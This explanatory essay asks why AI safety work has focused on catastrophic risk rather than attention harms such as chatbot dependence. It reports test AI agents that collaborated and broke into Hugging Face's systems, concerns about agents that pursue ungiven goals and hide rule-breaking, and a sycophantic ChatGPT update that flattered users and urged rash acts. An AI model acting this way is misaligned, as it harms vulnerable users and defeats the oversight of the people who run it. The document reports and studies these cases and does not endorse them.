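# Why AI safety advocates and regulators have focused less on attention harms than on catastrophic risks

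## What attention harms and catastrophic risks are, and who works on each

Attention harms are harms to users from AI products that capture their time and attention, including compulsive use, emotional dependence and the damage to mental health that can follow. They are one kind of near-term harm, a category that covers all the harm AI already does to people, including discrimination and fraud. Catastrophic risks are risks of AI-related disasters that cause mass deaths, vast damage or a lasting loss of human control. Those that involve human extinction or permanent disempowerment are called existential risks.

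Much of the work called AI safety is about catastrophic risk, and critics complain that it leaves attention harms to other people. This complaint is more accurate for some groups and years than for others. Technical safety researchers have written little about compulsive use, but many US state legislators took up chatbots in 2026.

### One case of each

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he took his own life. He had fallen in love with a character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas, and had told it about his suicidal thoughts. The character's replies never de-escalated the situation, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). The ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that his mother's lawsuit cites a journal entry saying he could not go a single day without talking to the character.

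Character.AI is a companion chatbot service that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The journal entry describes something close to emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and similar ones, with no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement did not determine how far the chatbot contributed to the death.

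Catastrophic risk has no matching case because no AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have to work from precursors. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

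In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the breach. The panel's default explanation is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

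How close the July breach came to a loss of control depends on the definition. The Panel means a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The July breach ended, so it does not meet the stricter definition, though it makes the February judgement look less secure. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

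Misuse could also cause a catastrophe. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The two kinds of harm are uncertain in different ways. Identifiable people have been hospitalized or have died after heavy chatbot use, but the chatbot's role is disputed. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. An AI-assisted pandemic would be undeniably harmful, but it is uncertain whether one will ever happen.

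For an individual victim, attention harms and catastrophic risks differ less in severity than the terms suggest, since attention harms range from lost sleep to death. Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old cybersecurity professional, received repeated assurances from ChatGPT that he had discovered a way to bend time. His lawyer told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he was involuntarily held several times in medical and mental health facilities and survived. Someone who dies by suicide loses as much as someone who dies in a pandemic, though most people affected by attention harms lose far less.

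The scale of attention harms is hard to compare with that of catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07% show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. With some 700 million weekly users, that is roughly a million people and 490,000 people, respectively. These figures count people who show signs in conversations, not injuries that ChatGPT caused. A catastrophe might kill far more people at once, up to everyone alive, or it might never occur.

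Many users recover from attention harms, and a company can withdraw a bad product within days, whereas extinction is permanent. But this comparison is between the worst catastrophes and typical attention harms. Some attention harms are also permanent, such as Setzer's death, and there is too little long-term research to know how years of dependence affect a child.

The user also takes part willingly, at least at first. Setzer kept returning to the app, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. Willing use makes attention harms hard to recognise, because a compulsive user and a satisfied one can look the same in a company's data. A 14-year-old's consent is weak, and adults can still feel drawn by a chatbot's flattery when they recognise it, as participants did in a focus group for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support.

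### How engagement optimisation works

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to increase how long, how often or how willingly people use it. Social media companies developed it for feeds. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a group drawn from platforms and universities, describe how most large platforms decide what a user sees. For each candidate item, software estimates the chance that this particular user will click on it, comment on it or go on watching. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

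score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected watch time + …

The platform puts the items with the highest scores at the top. It then records what the user does and uses this to improve later predictions. In practice the formula often has hundreds more terms. Engineers typically test a change to it on some users for a week or two before launching it.

Suppose a click counts as 1 point and a comment as 5. A useful article that a user has a 20% chance of clicking and a 2% chance of commenting on scores 0.30. An infuriating post with a 15% chance of a click and a 10% chance of a comment scores 0.65, so it ranks higher regardless of which one the user would rather read.

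This kind of ranking increases use. In 2020 experiments that gave people a mostly chronological feed instead, average time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

Users can engage more with a feed without getting what they want. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content near the edge of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds built on what participants said they wanted differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than a random ordering did. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the engagement order and the order people got by choosing which values to promote. What people say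 they want is not proof of their interests either, since people don't like to ask for low-quality content. But if engagement tracked their interests well, it should match their stated wishes at least as well as a random ordering does.

The company's long-run interest discourages the crudest version of this. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered, and after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that weighting for quality often keeps users longer. That gives platforms a reason to show better material, but not to want people to use the product less.

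A chatbot has no list of items to rank, so the target enters through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the steps for ChatGPT:

1. Engineers take a model that has already gone through general training and train it further on examples of ideal responses.
2. They give the model a prompt and have it generate responses.
3. They rate the responses with a set of reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like it.
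4. They update the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

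The users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. I know of no clearer case of users approving of chatbot behavior that didn't serve their interests, and the account comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake.

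Ratings of this kind also judge one reply at a time, so they miss harm that builds up over months of conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, points out that echoing a user's beliefs tends to score well in short-term evaluations.

Product features can add to the effect. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, and OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Many chatbots also end their replies by inviting another message, whether or not the user would do better to stop.

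All of these features have legitimate uses. OpenAI doesn't mention rewarding models for the time users spend with them when it describes its training, but it does look at usage patterns when it tests a new version. A company can therefore build a product that fosters dependence without anyone intending to.

### Who works on which harm

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It began to form in the early 2000s. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces its ideas to the study of existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good with the resources one has) and to longtermism, which gives people in the far future equal moral weight. Its members see their job as making sure very capable AI systems do what people intend. Many of them now work at frontier developers,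 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Definitions of AI safety often put catastrophic risk first or include nothing else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), argue against drawing any such sharp boundary around the field.

The AI ethics community works mainly on present social harms. It grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts that the community gained momentum when deployed systems began to produce visible, documented harms. Its two main conferences date from 2018. Its core subjects are fairness, accountability and transparency, so attention harms are not central to its agenda either.

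Campaigners for child safety and humane technology focused on social media before turning to AI. Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google in the early 2010s when he wrote a presentation asking colleagues to respect users' attention. In 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. The center's *Impact and Story* describes its move to generative AI as applying the same diagnosis of bad incentives to a new technology.

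Lawyers made a similar move. By December 2024, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Center were jointly representing parents against Character.AI (Michigan Public, 2024). Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Center, estimates that about 250 people have contacted it about harms they attribute to chatbots.

Consumer-protection regulators long predate AI chatbots. Congress created the US Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to police unfair competition, and in 1938 extended its authority to unfair or deceptive practices against consumers. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. These regulators examine whether a company misled or unfairly injured its customers, a test that applies to chatbots as well as diet pills.

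Government AI safety institutes are the newest organizations in the field. Britain set up the first around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration stressed misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity in frontier AI. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report's 2026 edition dropped some near-term harms (bias, privacy and copyright) to concentrate on emerging risks, but it kept several pages on attention harms, covering companion chatbots and emotional dependence.

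People often reduce this work to two opposing camps, safety and ethics. That view became more entrenched in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Other researchers replied that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harms the industry was already causing. This is the distraction claim, the argument that warnings about catastrophic risk take attention or resources from near-term harms.

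*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) called the two camps a caricature. It found real differences, above all over how likely uncontrollable AI is, but also much agreement on regulation and on the failings of technology companies, and many people who fit neither camp. This matters particularly for attention harms, whose most active campaigners came from the fight over social media and belonged to neither camp. People's beliefs can overlap in this way even though the research literatures rarely engage with each other, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found.

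## How research effort, funding and company interests are divided

### What technical researchers and developers write about

Technical AI researchers publish very little on attention harms. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) measured this by searching conference papers and company documents for two problems, which they call addiction and deskilling. They use "addiction" to cover compulsive use and emotional dependence. Deskilling means losing an ability by handing the task to AI, as when doctors who have worked with AI assistance get worse at colonoscopies without it. Only addiction is an attention harm, because people can lose a skill without using anything compulsively.

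The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on each kind of harm. The papers came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and from the main language-processing conferences. The total number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or roughly 12% of the 18,000 or so papers published that year. Only 10 of the 2025 papers, about one safety paper in 200, concerned cognitive or mental health.

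The search found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. One, from 2025, argues for regulating hyper-personalised AI before it becomes "digital heroin". The other, from 2023, is about software that learns when to suggest a break. Its stated aim is "sustainable optimization of long-term user engagement", which is unexpected for a paper on addiction.

The most common subjects were factual errors and misinformation, along with discrimination and hate speech. Far fewer papers covered malicious use, which includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, or violent, sexual or illegal content. Attention harms received less study than either weapons or other near-term harms. Fear of extinction does not by itself explain why so many papers study a chatbot's racial bias and almost none study its hold on a lonely user, since both are near-term harms.

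The count leaves out a large part of catastrophic risk because its keyword list has no terms for loss of control, such as "deception" or "power-seeking". So we can't use it to compare attention harms with the subject that most worries the AI safety community.

The list also misses some work on attention harms. The terms for addiction are "addiction", "addictive", "over-reliance", "dopamine" and "dependence", and those for mental health are similarly general. A paper on sycophancy or companion chatbots that used none of these words in its abstract would not count. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked the hits in company documents by hand, but there were too many conference papers to check, so they narrowed the search terms. They ask readers to trust the trend more than the exact numbers. That seems fair, because even if the search missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true figure for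 2025 would be 100, which is still only about 5% of safety papers.

The people who know how to build and retrain AI models have neglected attention harms, while researchers in other fields have studied them more. The studies of dependence that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite come mostly from journals on psychiatry, marketing, and technology in society. FAccT, one of the AI ethics community's two main conferences, published a taxonomy of the psychological risks of chatbots in 2025, though factual errors and misinformation were the most common subject there too.

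How much this matters depends partly on what people use chatbots for, and the evidence conflicts. A 2025 survey ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. A study of ChatGPT by the US National Bureau of Economic Research and OpenAI found that practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78% of use. The ChatGPT study used records of actual use, while the survey relied mainly on posts by Reddit users, who are probably not typical. Companionship is likely a minority use, but even a small share of 700 million users is a large number of people.

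Chalkidis and Søgaard collected technical reports, blog posts and system cards (documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and tests) from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. They counted a harm as considered if developers discussed it, tested for it or said they meant to reduce it, which is a low bar. Developers considered discrimination and hate speech from the start, and gave more attention to weapons and cyberattacks in the last two years. Chalkidis and Søgaard described concerns about over-reliance as "distinctly underplayed".

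These results cover 2022 to 2025. The newest OpenAI document in the sample is the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, two months before OpenAI changed its testing.

### A harm that falls between two research communities

The researchers who could study attention harms mostly co-author papers with others in their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other subjects. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. The 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML came too late to be included.

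They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written together. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same community.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people. To test this, they traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, as is common in academia.

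Their figures on distance also make the divide look smaller than the headline number does. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were unrelated to co-authorship. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was only 15.0%, so an ethics researcher is about as close to a random safety researcher as to another random ethics researcher. Half of the authors in the network had also matched keywords from both fields. People in the two communities do prefer co-authors from their own, but I would not call the divide very deep.

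Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers by what they discuss rather than who wrote them. They classified 95.4% of 3,555 papers under "disengagement", and found that 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other field. A language model scored the papers, and at first its scores agreed only moderately with those of human checkers. Not mentioning the other field is also weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on noisy sensor data has no reason to discuss discrimination.

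Their lists of risks place emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics and sycophancy under safety. The two are closely connected in practice. In a survey of almost 600 users of AI friendship apps, which Chalkidis and Søgaard discuss, users who found their chatbot agreeable were more prone to addictive use. Researchers who know how to make a model less flattering thus tend to publish in the safety literature, while those who study what happens to dependent users tend to publish in the ethics literature.

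The AI safety field also has its own ways of recruiting people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Ahmed and co-authors, describes four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, someone who reads the forums can get advice on a career in reducing catastrophic risk, enter a competition on the same subject and end up working at a frontier developer. The field has grown a great deal since then, but the paper helps explain why safety researchers don't take up a new kind of harm just because it is serious. A subject also needs mentors, grants and jobs, and catastrophic risk had those years before companion chatbots became popular.

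### Five explanations for the gap

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for their counts. They say these explanations rely heavily on their own perception, so they need checking against other evidence.

Companies work on harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content, because breaking the law can bring fines or shut them out of a market. This fits well with the lesser focus on attention harms in the years Chalkidis and Søgaard studied. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques, but they read the ban as covering only intentional ones, which would allow a product that fosters dependence by accident. China's rules on human-like chatbots, which include limits on usage time, date only from 2026.

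The law explains much less well what researchers and companies do work on. Few laws require chatbots to be factually accurate, yet accuracy is one of the most popular subjects. Developers also test whether their models help with cyberattacks, although *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, still described the US market as unregulated.

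Companies have a commercial reason to make AI accurate and inoffensive, since customers won't pay for a tool they can't trust and offensive output puts them off. Reducing compulsive use has no such commercial benefit. Chalkidis and Søgaard would like chatbots to suggest that heavy users stop, and to shut down after a set time if those users continue. They point out that this would directly reduce traffic and income.

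Chatbot companies don't always gain from heavier use, because they pay for computing every time somebody sends a message. Free plans already lock people out for hours once they have used up their allowance. Companies are evidently willing to limit use when it costs them money, and they could tie the same limits to a user's well-being. Anthropic has let some Claude models end conversations for the sake of the model's possible welfare, and Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that no similar measure protects the human. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions might save money if its heaviest users cut down but kept paying, while a company that sells advertising would lose revenue.

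The third explanation is that attention harms are less tangible. A slur or a violent image is visible on the screen, whereas dependence builds up over months and no single message contains it. That is true, but researchers also study other intangible harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard concede that factual errors can be hard to identify outside common knowledge. Loss of control is even less tangible, since nobody has seen a severe case, yet many researchers study it.

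The fourth explanation is that researchers can test for the popular subjects quickly. A team can write a few hundred questions with known answers, or try to trick a model into misbehaving, and have results before the next conference deadline. Academics need publications, so they choose subjects that produce results quickly. "Healthy use" is too vague a goal to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers making the same complaint about goals in ethics research, such as justice and inclusivity.

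Sycophancy is a good test of the easy-progress explanation because it is the part of the problem that researchers can measure in one exchange, by stating a false belief and seeing whether the model agrees. Safety researchers took up this part but largely neglected emotional dependence, where a study has to follow real people for months. I think easy progress fits the evidence best of the five explanations.

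The last explanation is industry influence on universities, but this doesn't seem to dictate what academics study. Companies have the computing power and can outbid any university for talent. According to this explanation, academics therefore end up examining and improving the companies' products and adopt their priorities. However, Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, and the ethics community has spent years on surveillance and discrimination, subjects that companies would be unlikely to choose for it. Chalkidis and Søgaard also found much the same ranking of subjects at FAccT as at the technical conferences.

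For attention harms, companies' control over data may matter more than their money. Researchers studying how people come to depend on ChatGPT need access to its users. One of the larger studies, which followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, was a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

The list leaves out the moral argument that preventing catastrophe should come first. That argument probably shapes what the AI safety community works on, but it can't explain much about the big conferences, where most safety papers are about other topics.

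### Where the money goes

Grant money seems to follow a similar pattern, judging by announced sums. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. It had long been the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. In October 2025, ten US foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to put people at the centre of AI's development.

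If spread evenly, Humanity AI's funding comes to $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy's single call was only part of its AI spending, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they are evidence that donors care about present harms as well as extinction.

Attention harms are not an obvious priority for either Humanity AI or funders of technical safety research. Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A project on children and chatbots might fit under education, but it would compete with schools' other questions about AI. Technical safety money could pay for research on sycophancy, a related subject. Child-safety groups have their own donors, but much of their work covers social media, games and chatbots together, so it is hard to say how much of that money goes to work on AI.

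Critics also worry about where safety money comes from. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. This is a disagreement among people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and Williams fears that the movement will fail to stop the companies. The same ties could make donors reluctant to attack a chatbot's business model, but that is a guess, and the low number of papers on dependence can be explained without it.

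### What developers test for before a release

Frontier developers set out their worst cases in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that year set thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattack and models that might resist human control, and Google added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

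Google's manipulation threshold is for models that somebody could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm on a large scale. Attention harms, such as a companion chatbot keeping a lonely person up until three in the morning, fall far short of it. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in the April 2025 revision and left it to its ordinary usage rules.

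OpenAI deals with dependence outside the framework. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs on new models, alongside its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. This was a real change, and the company documents in *Brainrot* predate it. But while the framework for weapons sets the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, OpenAI announced the emotional reliance test without saying what result would make it hold a model back.

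There is a decent reason to cover dependence with a standard test rather than a safety framework. Safety frameworks are for harms so large that a company should be ready to stop a release, while dependence is common and usually much milder. But a company can easily overrule a test with no agreed pass mark when the users in a trial love the new model, as they seemed to love the sycophantic update of April 2025.

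The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more weight to attention harms than the frameworks do. It has sections on eight kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the effect of AI on jobs, and it covers attention harms in part of the section on human autonomy. That is a small share of the report, but bias gets less. At the technical conferences, by contrast, bias ranks near the top and dependence at the bottom. Experts writing for governments evidently ranked the two differently from researchers writing for each other.

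### Whether companies would rather talk about extinction

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. Critics asked what the companies stood to gain.

A common explanation is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) both argue that a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful, which attracts investors. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports another suspected motive that is also unrelated to attention harms. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee thinks Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government to ban cheaper open-source rivals in the name of safety.

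Jacobin argues that the fantasy of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while other dangers lose priority. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies instead flood the debate with future risks.

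The critics mostly don't extend this charge to attention harms by arguing that companies prefer to discuss extinction because reducing compulsive use would cost them revenue now. ABC News lists the environmental impact of data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war as awkward subjects, but not dependence on chatbots. McNamee's theory is about rivals and share listings. Chalkidis and Søgaard do support part of the argument, that reducing compulsive use would cost companies revenue.

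In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that all of these stories, including the one about distraction, are clearly false. He first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some people were also willing to give up money to warn about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

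Alexander's second argument is about timing. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. Alexander adds that episodes like this would be incredibly dumb as corporate plots. David Krueger, a longtime researcher in the field, made the same point about timing to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that the concerns are a publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because they go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

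People who expressed fear of catastrophic AI risks in 2013 were not trying to raise the share price of a company founded years later. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, and it shows that the companies did not invent the subject.

The surveys and the old debates do much less to rebut the distraction claim, because a sincere belief can still be convenient. An executive can honestly fear extinction and also be glad that reporters ask about it instead of about harm to teenagers. The evidence shows what people believe, but not how companies choose which worries to raise in speeches and which to leave to their lawyers.

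The critics' evidence is weaker than Alexander's, however. They show that talk of extinction could benefit the companies and infer that this is why the companies do it. Some of what happened that September points the other way. Legum reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped plans to list the company in 2026 because of "everything happening with [AI] safety", which suggests that the warnings were not helping to sell shares. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, an expensive step if the aim was only to distract people from other issues.

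A comparison of three companies gives some evidence against the charge that AI companies talk about extinction to protect income from compulsive use. If the charge were true, the companies with the most such income should talk about extinction most. Meta depends on advertising and earns more the longer people stay, yet Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, was among the best-known people to dismiss the danger. Anthropic warns as loudly as any company, but it sells mainly to businesses, whose staff are unlikely to become emotionally attached to a coding tool. OpenAI fits the charge better, since it has a huge consumer product and a chief executive who talks about catastrophe. Three companies are too few to settle the matter.

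Internal documents would be better evidence. Cigarette companies' internal papers eventually showed what their executives had known and planned. The equivalent for AI would be a memo that weighs the cost of limiting heavy use and recommends talking about extinction instead, but none of these critics has produced one.

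## The argument that ranks catastrophic risk first

The moral case for putting catastrophic risk before other problems comes mainly from effective altruism and longtermism. It concerns where one more person or dollar would do the most good, so people can accept it and still take attention harms seriously. For example, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, cites reports of chatbots encouraging emotionally dependent teenagers to take their own lives. The nonprofit calls dangers like this "real and serious" and wants lots of people to work on them, but it still ranks the risks from more advanced AI higher.

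### The premises

The argument starts with a way of comparing problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that would go away if the effort doubled. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now, which matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

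(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because it makes people estimate each factor separately. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few researchers work on its causes. It may still be a poor problem to work on, because many scientists think they can't do much about it.

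The second premise is that extinction is irreversible. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the less deadly one could rebuild and civilisation might then last for a billion years.

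The third premise is that future people count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom concludes that, as a rule of thumb, anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

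Many people reject this premise. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* defends it with the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a forest, where a child steps on it 100 years later. Most people agree that the delay doesn't excuse the carelessness. But that child exists and gets hurt, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that the argument about extinction depends on, which is that it is bad if future children are never born.

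The argument can still hold if it leaves out future people, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. 80,000 Hours points out that reducing such a risk by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million people.

The fourth premise is that few others work on the problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI, meaning how to make it do what people intend and limit the damage if it doesn't. It estimates that a few thousand work across all the most important risks from advanced AI, about as many as one large conservation charity employs. Only tens of people focus on how a small group could use AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) gives this as a reason why adding people to work on power grabs might be even more valuable than adding them to work on AI takeover, but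 says the problem could look less pressing once more people have studied it.

The last premise is that time may be short. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) has fallen from 50 years away in 2020 to five. If AI that powerful is coming soon, people have only a few years to prevent a catastrophe but can keep improving chatbots for decades. This reason for postponing work on attention harms is weaker than it seems, because a safer chatbot in ten years won't help anyone who becomes dependent on one this year.

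Based on these premises, 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics almost equally at the top of its list. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change come next, and attention harms are in neither group.

### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. If everyone died, 8 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 320 billion life-years. Suppose chatbots severely harm 0.15% of a billion users, and each of those 1.5 million people loses the equivalent of 0.2 years of healthy life each year. The total loss would be 300,000 life-years a year, and a programme that cut this harm by 5% for five years would save 75,000 life-years.

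For the same money to do more good against extinction, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by more than

75,000 ÷ 320,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000023

or about 2.3 in 10 million.

Nobody has measured what the attention programme would cost, but funders have to guess. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the minimum returns that a project on existential risk should offer. The median is a 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ reduction in risk per dollar. At that rate, lowering the risk by 2.3 in 10 million costs $1.1 million, so the attention programme does more good only if it costs less. That is very little money for a 5% cut across a billion users. A research project would probably cost more, but a campaign that persuaded one big company to change how it trains its chatbot might cost less.

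Other assumptions give very different answers:

| What changes | Cut in extinction risk needed | Cost at the median rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 in 10 million | $1.1 million |
| Attention harm is ten times worse | 2.3 in 1 million | $11 million |
| It is ten times worse, and the programme cuts it by 50% | 2.3 in 100,000 | $108 million |
| Future people count, but existential risk stays at 20% a century | 3.8 in 1 billion | $17,000 |
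| Future people count, and 10¹⁶ of them live for 100 years each | 7.5 in 100 trillion | 35 cents |

In the last row, which uses Bostrom's count of future lives, 35 cents spent on existential risk does as much good as the whole attention programme. No realistic work on attention harms could do as much good per dollar. Some readers will take this as proof of how much the future matters, and others as a sign that the method is flawed.

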